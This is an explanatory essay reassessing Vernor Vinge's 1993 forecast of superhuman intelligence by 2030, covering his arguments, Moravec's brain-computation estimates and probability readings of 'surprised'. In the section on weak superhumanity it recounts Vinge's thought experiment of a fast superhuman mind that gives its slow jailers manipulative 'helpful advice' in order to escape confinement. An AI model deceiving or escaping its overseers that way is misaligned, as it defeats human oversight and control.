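# Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence by 2030, reassessed

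## The 1993 forecast and the argument behind it

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In March 1993 he forecast that technology would produce minds more intelligent than any human's, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity.

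Vinge was the son of two geographers. According to Artdaily's *Vernor Vinge innovative science fiction novelist dies at 79*, he took a degree in mathematics at Michigan State University in 1966 and then a doctorate in the subject at the University of California, San Diego. San Diego State University lists him in its computer science department from 1972 to 2000. He then retired to write full-time, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. By 1993 he had been publishing fiction for 28 years. His novella *True Names* (1981) put computer hackers into a shared virtual world some years before most readers had heard of one, and his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) shared the Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes. He died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024. Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* credits his 1993 paper with introducing the idea of the technological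 singularity, although he had already been using the word for about a decade.

### The essay and its two dates

The paper began as a talk at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. The organisers wanted speculation about the distant future and, according to the foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), chose keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two different fields. Vinge qualified as a scientist who also wrote fiction. Another speaker was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whose estimates of computing power Vinge used in his argument. Much of the rest of the programme concerned space, including Mars rovers, rocket engines and the colonisation of the galaxy.

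The abstract of Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, opens with the forecast: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." It adds: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." A few paragraphs into the text, Vinge states the forecast more carefully: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

Vinge gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast of something "within thirty years" has no fixed deadline if each new enthusiast starts the count again. Vinge called this a "relative-time ambiguity" and wanted to avoid it. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a lightly edited version that winter. That version, Vinge (1993), *Technological Singularity*, has no abstract but keeps the sentence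 about 2005 and 2030.

In the essay's four parts, Vinge defines the Singularity and predicts when it will happen, asks whether anything could prevent it, looks at ways of reaching it other than AI, and imagines the best outcome anyone could ask for, which he still finds deeply strange.

Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point where the usual rules stop working. He used it on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon in 1982, and first put it in print in a column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*, compares the coming change to the centre of a black hole and adds that it already haunted science-fiction writers, who could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier. His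 colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technical progress accelerating towards a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the arrival of superhuman minds was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches".

In a 2008 interview, which Orban published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge recalled meeting Moravec at the 1982 conference. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity". He thought a person who took part in the transition would find it smooth and intelligible, and he intended to "ride that curve" himself.

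### From faster hardware to runaway progress

Vinge based his thirty-year forecast largely on the trend in computer hardware, which he said had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for several decades. If the curve continued, machines would eventually match the raw processing power of a human brain, a point known as hardware parity. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he cited put it ten to forty years away. He thought it was probably foolish to expect a machine to equal a human mind before parity, though he allowed for the far-fetched possibility that someone could get a human-level mind out of weaker hardware by accepting that it would think very slowly.

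Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would require more than powerful hardware. He expected creating the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation". If programmers need many attempts, and each attempt needs a machine at least as powerful as a brain, then they will succeed only some time after hardware matches the brain, by which point it will be substantially more powerful. Vinge could therefore use the hardware trend as his main guide to the date while still forecasting a later date than the trend alone would suggest.

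Vinge devoted little of the essay to the step from human-level to superhuman intelligence. He noted that most of the controversy about AI concerned whether a machine could match a human at all. If one could, he saw little doubt that people could build something more intelligent shortly afterwards.

Vinge argued that once minds above the human level do the research, it will go faster and could produce a still more intelligent mind in less time than the last one took. He supported this with an analogy from evolution. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because the only way to test a variation is for real creatures to live or die by it. Humans can run the test in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such tests at much higher speed would surpass humans as humans surpass other animals.

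He also argued that nobody would stop the process. Advances in automation give whoever has them an economic, military, or even artistic advantage, so a law against these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought the Singularity would happen if it was possible at all. But he took seriously that it might not be, and described what the world would look like in that case.

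Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI; large computer networks that might "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity; connections between people and computers so close that the user would count as superhumanly intelligent; and biological improvement of the human brain. All but the biological route depended largely on better computer hardware. Vinge called the routes through networks and close human-computer connections intelligence amplification, and thought this was very likely much easier than AI alone, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. As modest examples, he proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and suggested that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Having several routes made him more confident, since if one failed, the others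 would remain open.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that intelligent machines would build better ones was almost thirty years old when Vinge spoke. The British mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1965, in a paper that grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note in the paper reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention humans ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable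 than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

Vinge quoted the passage at length and accepted the loop, but he did not believe the proviso would hold. He thought people could no more use such a machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

Good's argument does not specify how the better mind would differ from a human one or how fast the loop of improvements would run. The same reasoning fits a series of improvements that takes an afternoon and one that takes fifty years. Vinge addressed both questions.

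### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. Weak superhumanity is a human-level mind that runs faster. He introduced it while arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler, who believed that people could lock up a superhuman machine and use its results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being held by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that one week for the jailers is about 19,000 years for the prisoner. He had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

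Strong superhumanity is a mind of higher quality than extra speed could produce. Vinge admitted that it was hard to describe precisely, and used a dog to show that the difference is real. A dog's mind running at enormous speed would live through a thousand years of dog life in a short time, but it is hard to believe that this would produce any human insight. If the dog's mind were rewired first, the result might be different. He suspected that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves, so that the boundary between one self and another would shift. He complained that most speculation assumed weak superhumanity, while the best guesses about life after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

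In their closing panel, the speakers at VISION-21 disagreed about whether thinking faster makes a mind more intelligent. In NASA's published transcript, Moravec argued that a machine that is like us but faster is smarter, because it can tackle bigger problems in the time available. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, agreed that people measure one another's intelligence largely by speed. The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, replied that relativity would have been an impressive achievement even if it had taken Einstein fifty years.

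### Hard and soft takeoff

The transition from roughly human-level machines to superhuman ones is now called takeoff. A hard takeoff takes hours or days, while a soft takeoff takes years or decades.

In the 1993 essay, Vinge leaned towards a fast takeoff without committing himself. He wrote that the change might come "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and that the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers responsible. The essay doesn't use the terms "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff", which Vinge (2005) defined in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. A soft takeoff lasts years, perhaps with people still arguing about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff lasts perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning. He was hopeful about the soft kind and found it very difficult to be optimistic about the hard kind.

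Vinge told Orban in 2008 that most of his friends who discussed the subject thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely. He took the possibility seriously because of two analogies. The first was that early humans must have seemed impossibly quick and adaptable to the animals around them. The second was Slammer, a self-copying program that spread across the internet in 2003. He recalled studies finding that it reached nearly all the machines open to it within about 20 minutes, and he reasoned that a superhuman mind living on a network might spread in an afternoon.

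Writers have since used "hard takeoff" more loosely. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, defines a hard takeoff as one that takes anywhere from minutes to months.

### What a language model is

During the VISION-21 panel, Landis asked how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. Vinge thought "design" was too strong a word if it meant understanding the finished product completely. He said developers of the largest systems were already using tools to generate partial solutions, keeping what worked and doing more of it. The makers of a mind produced this way would not understand it, he said, just as parents do not fully understand their children. Moravec gave the example of robot vision programs, which programmers in the 1970s wrote by hand, adjusting a few settings at the end. By 1993 computers were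 about a hundred times faster, and the best programs had several thousand settings, which a second program tuned automatically by trying values and checking the performance.

Automatic tuning of this general sort, on a vastly larger scale, produced the AI systems of 2026. Most of the prominent ones are language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a probability close to 1. To generate text, the program picks a likely word or fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

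The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training starts with random values and runs through an enormous collection of text, including books, web pages and computer code. At each point the model predicts the next fragment, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual one. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right fragment, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1, about 0.7 for 0.5, and zero for certainty. The program uses calculus to work out how to adjust each parameter to make the error slightly smaller, makes the adjustment, and continues through trillions of fragments in all. Grammar, facts and some ability to reason all help with prediction, and the model picks them up without anyone writing rules for them.

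After this stage, a model has only been trained to continue text, so developers train it further to answer questions. They show it examples of good answers and adjust it towards the answers that human judges or other models prefer. They also have it make many attempts at problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or programming, and reinforce whatever led to the correct solutions. Training on such problems has produced models that write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer.

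Developers can connect a model to other software. The software runs some of the model's text as commands, for example to search the web or to edit a file and test the result, and returns the outcome as more text for the model to continue from. A model that works towards a goal in this loop is called an agent, and it can work for hours without a person typing anything.

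## What the forecast says and what would fulfil it

Whether systems of this kind could fulfil Vinge's forecast depends on what he forecast. He restated it at least nine times between 1997 and 2018. He kept the year 2030 but changed the wording, and some of the changes affect what would count as the forecast being wrong.

### The restatements from 1997 to 2018

Interviewers and audiences kept asking Vinge whether he had changed his mind. Natasha Vita-More asked him in 1997, and Max More published the answer in a tribute after Vinge's death. In 2003 Vinge added notes to the essay, including one about the dates. He answered the question again in *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview in *Reason*. He then wrote the closing essay for *The Singularity*, a special report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008).

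Two interviews followed in 2009. Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009) quotes from one, and a science-fiction convention published the other, McCauley (2009), *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, in its newsletter. Vinge discussed the dates again in his notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010), and in Ottinger (2011), *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*. The latest version is in Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), a three-question interview in the management consultancy's magazine.

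| Date | Source | Surprised if before | Surprised if after | Conditions and qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge, the original essay | 2005 | 2030 | None in the sentence itself |
| 1997 | More | 2004 | 2030 | Not a certainty, only "one of the more plausible scenarios" |
| 2003 | Vinge, notes to the essay | 2005 | 2030 | None; the range is still "reasonable" |
| 2007 | Reason | 2005 | 2030 | It may not happen at all |
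| 2008 | Zorpette and Horgan | not mentioned | 2030 | No "showstopping catastrophes" |
| April 2009 | Boing Boing | not mentioned | 2030 | None in the words quoted |
| October 2009 | McCauley | 2005 | 2030 | No catastrophe such as nuclear war |
| 2010 | Vinge, conference notes | 2005 | 2030 | "Most likely non-catastrophic outcome" |
| 2011 | Ottinger | not mentioned | 2030 | No catastrophe such as world nuclear war |
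| 2018 | Roland Berger | not mentioned | 2030 | It must be possible; no civilization-ending catastrophe |

The 2004 in the 1997 interview is probably a slip, since Vinge told Vita-More in the same answer that his estimate had not changed.

Vinge mostly stopped mentioning the lower bound once 2005 had passed, because that half of the forecast had come true and no longer predicted anything. He joked about it to *Reason*, repeating that he would be surprised by anything before 2005 and adding "I'll stand by that!" In *IEEE Spectrum* he omitted it even when describing what he had written in 1993. He gave it again in October 2009 and in 2010, when quoting himself, but not after that. He deserves a little credit for the lower bound, because I. J. Good had expected superhuman intelligence in the twentieth century.

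In 2010 Vinge wrote that he still held to the same schedule and still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future.

Vinge's wording also changed on whether superhuman intelligence might never arrive. His 1993 sentence, read literally, leaves that possibility open, because an event that never happens does not happen after 2030 either. In 2008, 2009 and 2011 he made the stronger statement that he would be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030, which covers "never" as well. The 2018 version opens with "If such a development is possible", which returns the forecast to roughly what the 1993 sentence says. The 1993 essay had already allowed that the Singularity might be impossible, and in 2018 Vinge put that doubt in the same sentence as the date.

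### Means, creation and the end of the human era

In 1993 Vinge claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence by March 2023, that it would be created between 2005 and 2030, and that the human era would end shortly after.

The gap between 2023 and 2030 partly reflects the difference between having the means to create superhuman intelligence and actually creating it. It also reflects two degrees of confidence. Just before the sentence about 2005 and 2030, Vinge wrote that he believed the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "will occur during the next thirty years". So he expected it by 2023, and would be surprised by a delay only if it lasted past 2030.

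The claim about means is hard to check because people usually recognise that they had the means to do something only after somebody has done it. Vinge was right about the means if a laboratory builds a superhuman mind in 2029 with the computers and methods of 2023, but not if it needs a new idea first. The creation of such a mind is a better test, and Vinge seems to have regarded it as his real forecast. When McCauley read him the line about technological means and asked whether the world was on track at about the half-way point, Vinge answered with the 2005-2030 window.

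Vinge gave no date for "shortly after", and he seems to have changed his mind about how soon that would be. In the 1993 essay he wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the Singularity, and answered that people would be in the "Post-Human era". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of technology predictions, he said that machines smarter than any human would soon follow machines as smart as humans, and that this would end the human era. By 2003 he allowed for a soft takeoff that might take decades, "perhaps more than a century". On that view, people could still be running most of their own affairs in 2060 even if superhuman intelligence arrived in 2029.

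In remarks that More quotes, Vinge described the end of the human era as a time when the human race would no longer be "at center stage" and other intelligences would drive events. He listed extinction as a possibility, but the human era could end without it.

Readers have often merged the three claims. A LessWrong post, *Deep Dive The Coming Technological Singularity* (2023), says Vinge predicted the end of human dominance for around 2023, which attaches his date for the means to the most dramatic of the consequences. The science journalist John Horgan made a different mistake in the *IEEE Spectrum* report. He described Ray Kurzweil's hope that people will merge with machines and live on as immortal software, then wrote that this would happen "no later than 2030, according to Vinge". Vinge had said only that he would be surprised if a superhuman mind appeared later than that, and his forecast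 did not depend on what became of people afterwards.

### Sterling's objection

In June 2004 the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling gave a talk in San Francisco in which he criticized the idea of the Singularity, with some affection. According to the summary that his hosts published, Sterling (2004), *The Singularity*, he called it an "end-of-history notion" that was showing its age like most others. He said that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. Computer networks had sped up greatly but water networks had not, and the world was running short of water. He also used one of Vinge's own lines against him, saying that a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed, sounded like a great description of the present.

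The world was still intelligible in 2004, but this doesn't count against Vinge's date, because he had said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005.

Sterling was right, though, to treat intelligibility as part of what Vinge had claimed. In an analogy that More quotes, Vinge said you could bring Mark Twain forward to 1997 and explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and he would probably love it, but a goldfish brought forward would stay "permanently clueless". Vinge thought that people after the Singularity would be in the goldfish's position, and people in 2004 were clearly still in Twain's.

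However, the analogy is a poor test. Sterling guessed that people living after a Singularity wouldn't feel they were "post" anything and would find most of their world banal. He also expected several Singularities on different schedules, and expected the process to be messy. If he was right, nobody could date the event by asking people whether they could still follow what was going on.

His other, more serious complaint was that the whole paradox depended on "this magic term 'intelligence'", and that people who don't define their terms can easily divide by zero and get an infinite answer. Vinge did leave the term undefined in his 1993 essay. He wrote of "greater than human intelligence" without specifying how much greater, or at what.

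### Four readings of the threshold

Vinge cannot have meant only that a machine would do better than any human at some intellectual tasks, which is the least demanding reading of his forecast. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so on this reading the event came eight years before his lower bound. In a 2007 interview, IT World Canada's *AI will surpass human intelligence after 2020*, Vinge called that result better-than-human performance "in a single, limited problem area" and looked forward to success in others. His 1993 remark about the top marks a PhD with a good workstation could get also counts against this reading, since he did not conclude from them that the Singularity had happened.

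A machine that could do most paid work would still fall short of Vinge's forecast, although it would be a much bigger development and economists could measure it. In the 1993 essay, Vinge listed the automation of "higher and higher level jobs" among the symptoms people should see as the Singularity approached, so he expected it to come before the Singularity itself. A machine that does most jobs as well as the people who hold them is also only at about the human level, which Vinge distinguished from superhuman intelligence. He told Wired (2012) that human-level AI would be "a world-shaking event", while what followed superhuman AI would be "fundamentally unintelligible".

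The third reading comes from a definition that Vinge used repeatedly from 2007 onwards. In Vinge (2007), *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he defined the Singularity as the point at which people create, or become, "creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". He gave the same definition to Reason and IT World Canada that year, and opened his 2010 notes with it, directly above the dates. It is the definition that appears most often in his own words and closest to the forecast.

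The forecast does not require strong superhumanity, because in 1993 Vinge described weak superhumanity, which is only a matter of speed, as a "form of superintelligence". His comparisons do suggest the more demanding reading. He wrote that events after the Singularity would be as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm, and thinking faster would not enable a flatworm to understand opera. But he expected strong superhumanity to result from the event he was forecasting, so it is not a condition for fulfilling the forecast.

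His words therefore best support the third reading, that the forecast comes true when some mind surpasses humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. He settled on this definition fourteen years after he made the forecast, but Good's definition, which he quoted with approval in 1993, already required a machine to far outdo even the cleverest human. The forecast's phrase "greater than human intelligence" does sound like a lower bar, and in *IEEE Spectrum* he was still using the looser phrase "more than human intelligence".

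The definition doesn't require physical skill, as some others do. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who also wrote for the *IEEE Spectrum* report, thought that true AI would need the eyesight of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Vinge expected robots more agile than human athletes, but he didn't make them part of the Singularity and thought they would probably appear before it.

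The forecast doesn't require unlimited growth either. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, told the magazine that engineers would build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly, but that there would be "no singularity, no runaway growth in intelligence". Vinge had already explained to More and Vita-More that by "Singularity" he meant the arrival of creatures smarter than humans, not some variable blowing up to infinity. The machines Hawkins predicted would meet that definition.

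Vinge's definition requires a machine to surpass humans in every intellectual activity, so one that outdid all human mathematicians, programmers and novelists would still fall short if it had a single lasting weakness. In his *IEEE Spectrum* essay, Vinge borrowed an image from the economist Robin Hanson, in which the tasks that only humans can do are dry land and the machines are a rising sea. By the end of the 1990s the land had shrunk from a continent to an archipelago, and Vinge asked whether any of the islands was safe. By his definition, the forecast comes true when there are no intellectual tasks left that only humans can do.

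Vinge may not have worried about the exact threshold because he thought machines would quickly move past it. He wrote that the best answer to whether computers would ever be as smart as humans was probably "Yes, but only briefly." If he was right, the four readings would all come true soon after one another, and it would hardly matter which one a judge picked. But if machines improve unevenly, the readings may come true years apart.

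Whichever reading one takes, the forecast remains somewhat vague, because Vinge never said whether the humans in the comparison were average or the best in each field. His 1995 phrase "smarter than any human" suggests the best. In his September 2005 talk he compared the new minds with "present-day humans", so people who improve themselves don't raise the standard. In the same talk he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If groups of people counted, the event would have happened thousands of years ago, so the comparison has to be with individuals.

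That causes trouble for his route through computer networks and their users. He admitted in 2008 that this route was the most likely to leave room for argument about whether the Singularity had happened. But according to the headline of Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, he predicted a few years later that it will be "very obvious". Brooks expected a period rather than an event, with machines growing a little more intelligent in each generation. If he is right, people may agree that the threshold has been crossed but disagree by several years about when.

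### Whether the catastrophe condition makes the forecast untestable

Vinge told McCauley in 2009 that he would amend his statement about the timeline to exclude catastrophes such as nuclear war. He had already made an exception for war before the 1993 forecast. Broderick (2001), *Excerpts from The Spike*, quotes the afterword to the 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, where Vinge told readers that they would live through the Singularity themselves if there was no general war.

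The condition does little to protect Vinge's forecast, because nobody could overlook a world nuclear war or the collapse of civilisation, and a defender of the forecast could not invent one afterwards. Neither had happened by December 2026. If 2030 ends without either, and without superhuman intelligence, the condition will have held and the outcome Vinge said would surprise him will have happened.

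A war that destroyed the main chip factories could set AI back by several years and leave civilisation standing. It might well count as "showstopping" but hardly as "civilization-ending", so whether it would excuse a miss depends on which version of the forecast one uses. In the strictest version, from 2018, Vinge said that only civilization-ending catastrophes could "prevent or postpone" the event. A treaty that slowed AI down would not excuse a miss. Vinge had argued since 1993 that laws could not stop the process, so a successful law would show he was wrong about that as well as about the date. A catastrophe caused by superhuman machines would fulfil the forecast. Vinge said in 2005 that the Singularity could be catastrophic.

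The phrase "If such a development is possible" is the more serious problem because nobody can observe that superhuman intelligence is impossible, as they could observe a nuclear war. In January 2031 a defender of the 2018 version could say that superhuman intelligence had been impossible all along and that Vinge had allowed for this. Events could still prove that version wrong, though it may take decades. If superhuman intelligence arrives in 2045 after two peaceful decades, then it was possible, no catastrophe delayed it, and Vinge was wrong. The versions of 2008, April 2009 and 2011 don't contain the phrase, so people can judge them on the last day of 2030.

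### Turning "surprised" into probabilities

Vinge never said what probability he meant by "surprised", and a surprising outcome is still possible. If we assume a probability, we can calculate how confident he should still have been in his forecast at the end of 2026, had he lived until then and the event not yet happened.

Suppose he gave a 90% chance to the years from 2005 to 2030, spread evenly, a 5% chance to anything earlier, and a 5% chance to anything later, including never. Each of the 26 years from 2005 to 2030 then gets 90 ÷ 26, or about 3.5 percentage points. If the event has not happened by the end of 2026, only the 13.8 points for 2027 to 2030 and the 5 points for the period after 2030 remain. The chance that it happens by 2030 is then 13.8 ÷ 18.8, or about 73%. He should still have thought it likely that the event would come in time, though less so than at the beginning of 2005,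 when the same calculation gives 95%.

The chance that the forecast comes true depends heavily on what "surprised" means. If Vinge put 80% on the window, spread evenly, and 10% on either side, the last four years hold 12.3 points against 10 for everything later, and the chance falls to about 55%. At 12% on either side, it drops just below half. The difference between these readings would have seemed negligible to almost everyone in 1993, but after 22 years of the window, it determines whether the forecast is more likely to succeed or fail.

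The sum also treats "never" as a small part of the last 5%, and Vinge may have thought it much more likely than that. Vinge (2005), *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, warned computing specialists against accepting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. He gave four scenarios and called the Singularity the most likely of those that weren't disasters, but he could still have put its probability well below one half.

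Vinge may instead have seen a 20% chance that superhuman intelligence was impossible, and meant the 90% and the two 5% shares to apply only if it was possible. In that case, if it had not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance of its arriving by 2030 would be about 32%, and the chance that it was impossible would have risen from 20% to 57%. Assuming it was possible, the chance of its arriving by 2030 would still be 73%, which is the figure that fits the 2018 wording.

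The even spread is doubtful too. It implies that 2005 was as likely as 2030, and that the chance then dropped implausibly from 3.5 points in a single year to 5 points for all later years combined. A better curve could put either less or more weight on the last four years. In 1993 Vinge wished he were looking at these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", which suggests a date around 2013, and he told an audience in 1995 that some enthusiasts had formed a 2014 Club. If most of his 90 points belonged near the middle of the window and only 5 were left for the last four years, the 73% becomes 50%. But he also expected a long period of false starts after the hardware was ready, and Broderick understood him to expect the event by perhaps 2025 or 2030. If the last four years held 25 of the 90 points, the 73% becomes 83%.

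All these figures describe what Vinge said he believed. The calculation uses only one fact from the years since 1993, that the event has not happened yet. It leaves out how fast computers improved and what AI systems can do in late 2026. Someone who shared Vinge's confidence in 1993 and had learned only that one fact since could reasonably arrive at 73%, but anyone who has followed the news has better evidence.

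## The hardware calculation that produced the dates

Vinge's dates depended on estimates of the human brain's computing power and of how fast computers were improving. He relied on Hans Moravec and the 1992 workshop for both, and cited Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*.

### From the retina to the brain

Nobody can read a brain's computing power off a meter, so Moravec started with a part of it whose job engineers already knew how to program. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does some processing before it passes anything on. About a million fibres leave it, each carrying a signal about an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs do similar work. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, reckoned that such a program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, which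 gives:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec put the retina at 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated its speed at 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

The estimate Vinge knew in 1993 was ten times smaller, at ten trillion operations per second. *The Universal Robot* repeats this figure from Moravec's 1988 book and equates it with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. Both versions use the same value for the retina and differ only in how they scale it up to the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains that he first scaled by the number of neurons, then switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. By his 1998 figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many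 neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count alone would give one trillion, a hundredth of the result from volume. The 1988 figure lies halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

An estimate of 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain works out to 1,000 per second for each of its 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed efficient programs that would reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does without simulating each neuron.

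In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. He calculated that an ordinary computer would need about 3 million MIPS to examine chess positions as fast as Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain were ten times as powerful, the fraction would be one three-hundredth, which seems about as plausible. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called the step to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation".

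Hans Moravec got his dates by extrapolating the falling price of computing. In 1988 he expected a $10 million supercomputer to perform ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. In 1998 he raised the target tenfold but still expected supercomputers to exceed it within a decade and home computers to reach it before 2030. The dates hardly changed because computers had started improving faster. According to his data, their power doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

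Moravec thought the cheap machine mattered more. He asked why anyone would use a $20 million computer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available at low cost. He wrote that AI research would have to wait until the computing power became affordable.

### The 1992 workshop and the parity formula

In August 1992, the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". Vinge described it in his essay, citing a personal communication from Kurt Thearling. The participants disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of it. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people believed, in which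 case the computers of the day might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

If computing power doubles at a steady rate, a simple formula turns each of these gaps into a date:

years to parity = doubling time × log₂(gap)

The gap is the brain's power divided by the computer's, and log₂ of the gap is the number of doublings needed to close it. A factor of a thousand takes about ten doublings, or 15 years at 18 months each, which gives 2007. A factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or 50 years, which gives 2042. So two camps that disagreed about the brain's power by a factor of ten million disagreed about the date by only 35 years. This is why anyone could hope to get a useful date from such poor estimates. The doubling time matters too, since the same gaps give 2012 and 2058 if each doubling takes two years, and 2002 and 2025 if it takes one.

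The majority's range was 2002 to 2032, and Vinge's window was 2005 to 2030. He never wrote that he took the window from the workshop, but since he relied mostly on hardware, it is reasonable to infer that he took the range and trimmed it slightly. The range is probably wide as much because of differences in machine price as because of uncertainty about the brain, since Moravec's dates were 2010 for the $10 million machine and 2030 for the $1,000 machine.

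The formula also comes close to Vinge's dates if we start from the computers of the time. The fastest was NEC's SX-3, with a peak of 22 billion FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second), according to Bell (1992), in *Ultracomputers*. Moravec's ten trillion is about 450 times as much. Reaching it takes nearly nine doublings, or 13 years, which gives 2005. Personal computers managed about 10 MIPS in 1993, according to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*. That was a millionth of what was needed, and closing the gap takes 20 doublings, or 30 years, which gives 2023, Vinge's date for having the means. Vinge published no such calculation, and the match may be luck. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec assumed a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, or one doubling every two years, which moves the dates to 2010 and 2033.

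Vinge expected the software to come some time after parity, so his window should start and end later than the workshop's range. It starts three years later but ends two years earlier. He must have thought parity was unlikely to come as late as the 2030s, but he gave no reason.

### When computers passed the estimates

Moravec's hardware forecasts held up well. In 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator ran at about 36 trillion FLOP/s, well above his 1988 figure for the brain. He had predicted that a $10 million machine would reach ten trillion operations per second by 2010. As he later noted, Virginia Tech had exceeded that speed by 2004 with 1,100 linked Apple computers, for about $6 million.

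The cheap machine also came early. In 2017 Nvidia began selling a $699 graphics card that could do about 11 trillion FLOP/s, thirteen years before the date he gave in 1988. The target he set in 1998 took longer. In 2025 a card ten times as fast cost $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, not including the rest of the computer.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, made a more careful estimate of the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One counts the operations a computer would need to model the brain's neurons and synapses in enough detail to perform the same tasks. Another, which Moravec used, takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do and scales up the machine's computation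 to the size of the whole brain. A third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that computing physically requires.

Carlsmith gave most weight to the first method, which produced estimates he found plausible between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He trusted Moravec's method less, both because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and because it is unclear how much computing it would take to imitate the retina fully. Some newer models of retinal neurons suggested higher numbers. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a thousand trillion, is enough to do what a brain does, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. He also stressed that neuroscientists had not reached a consensus.

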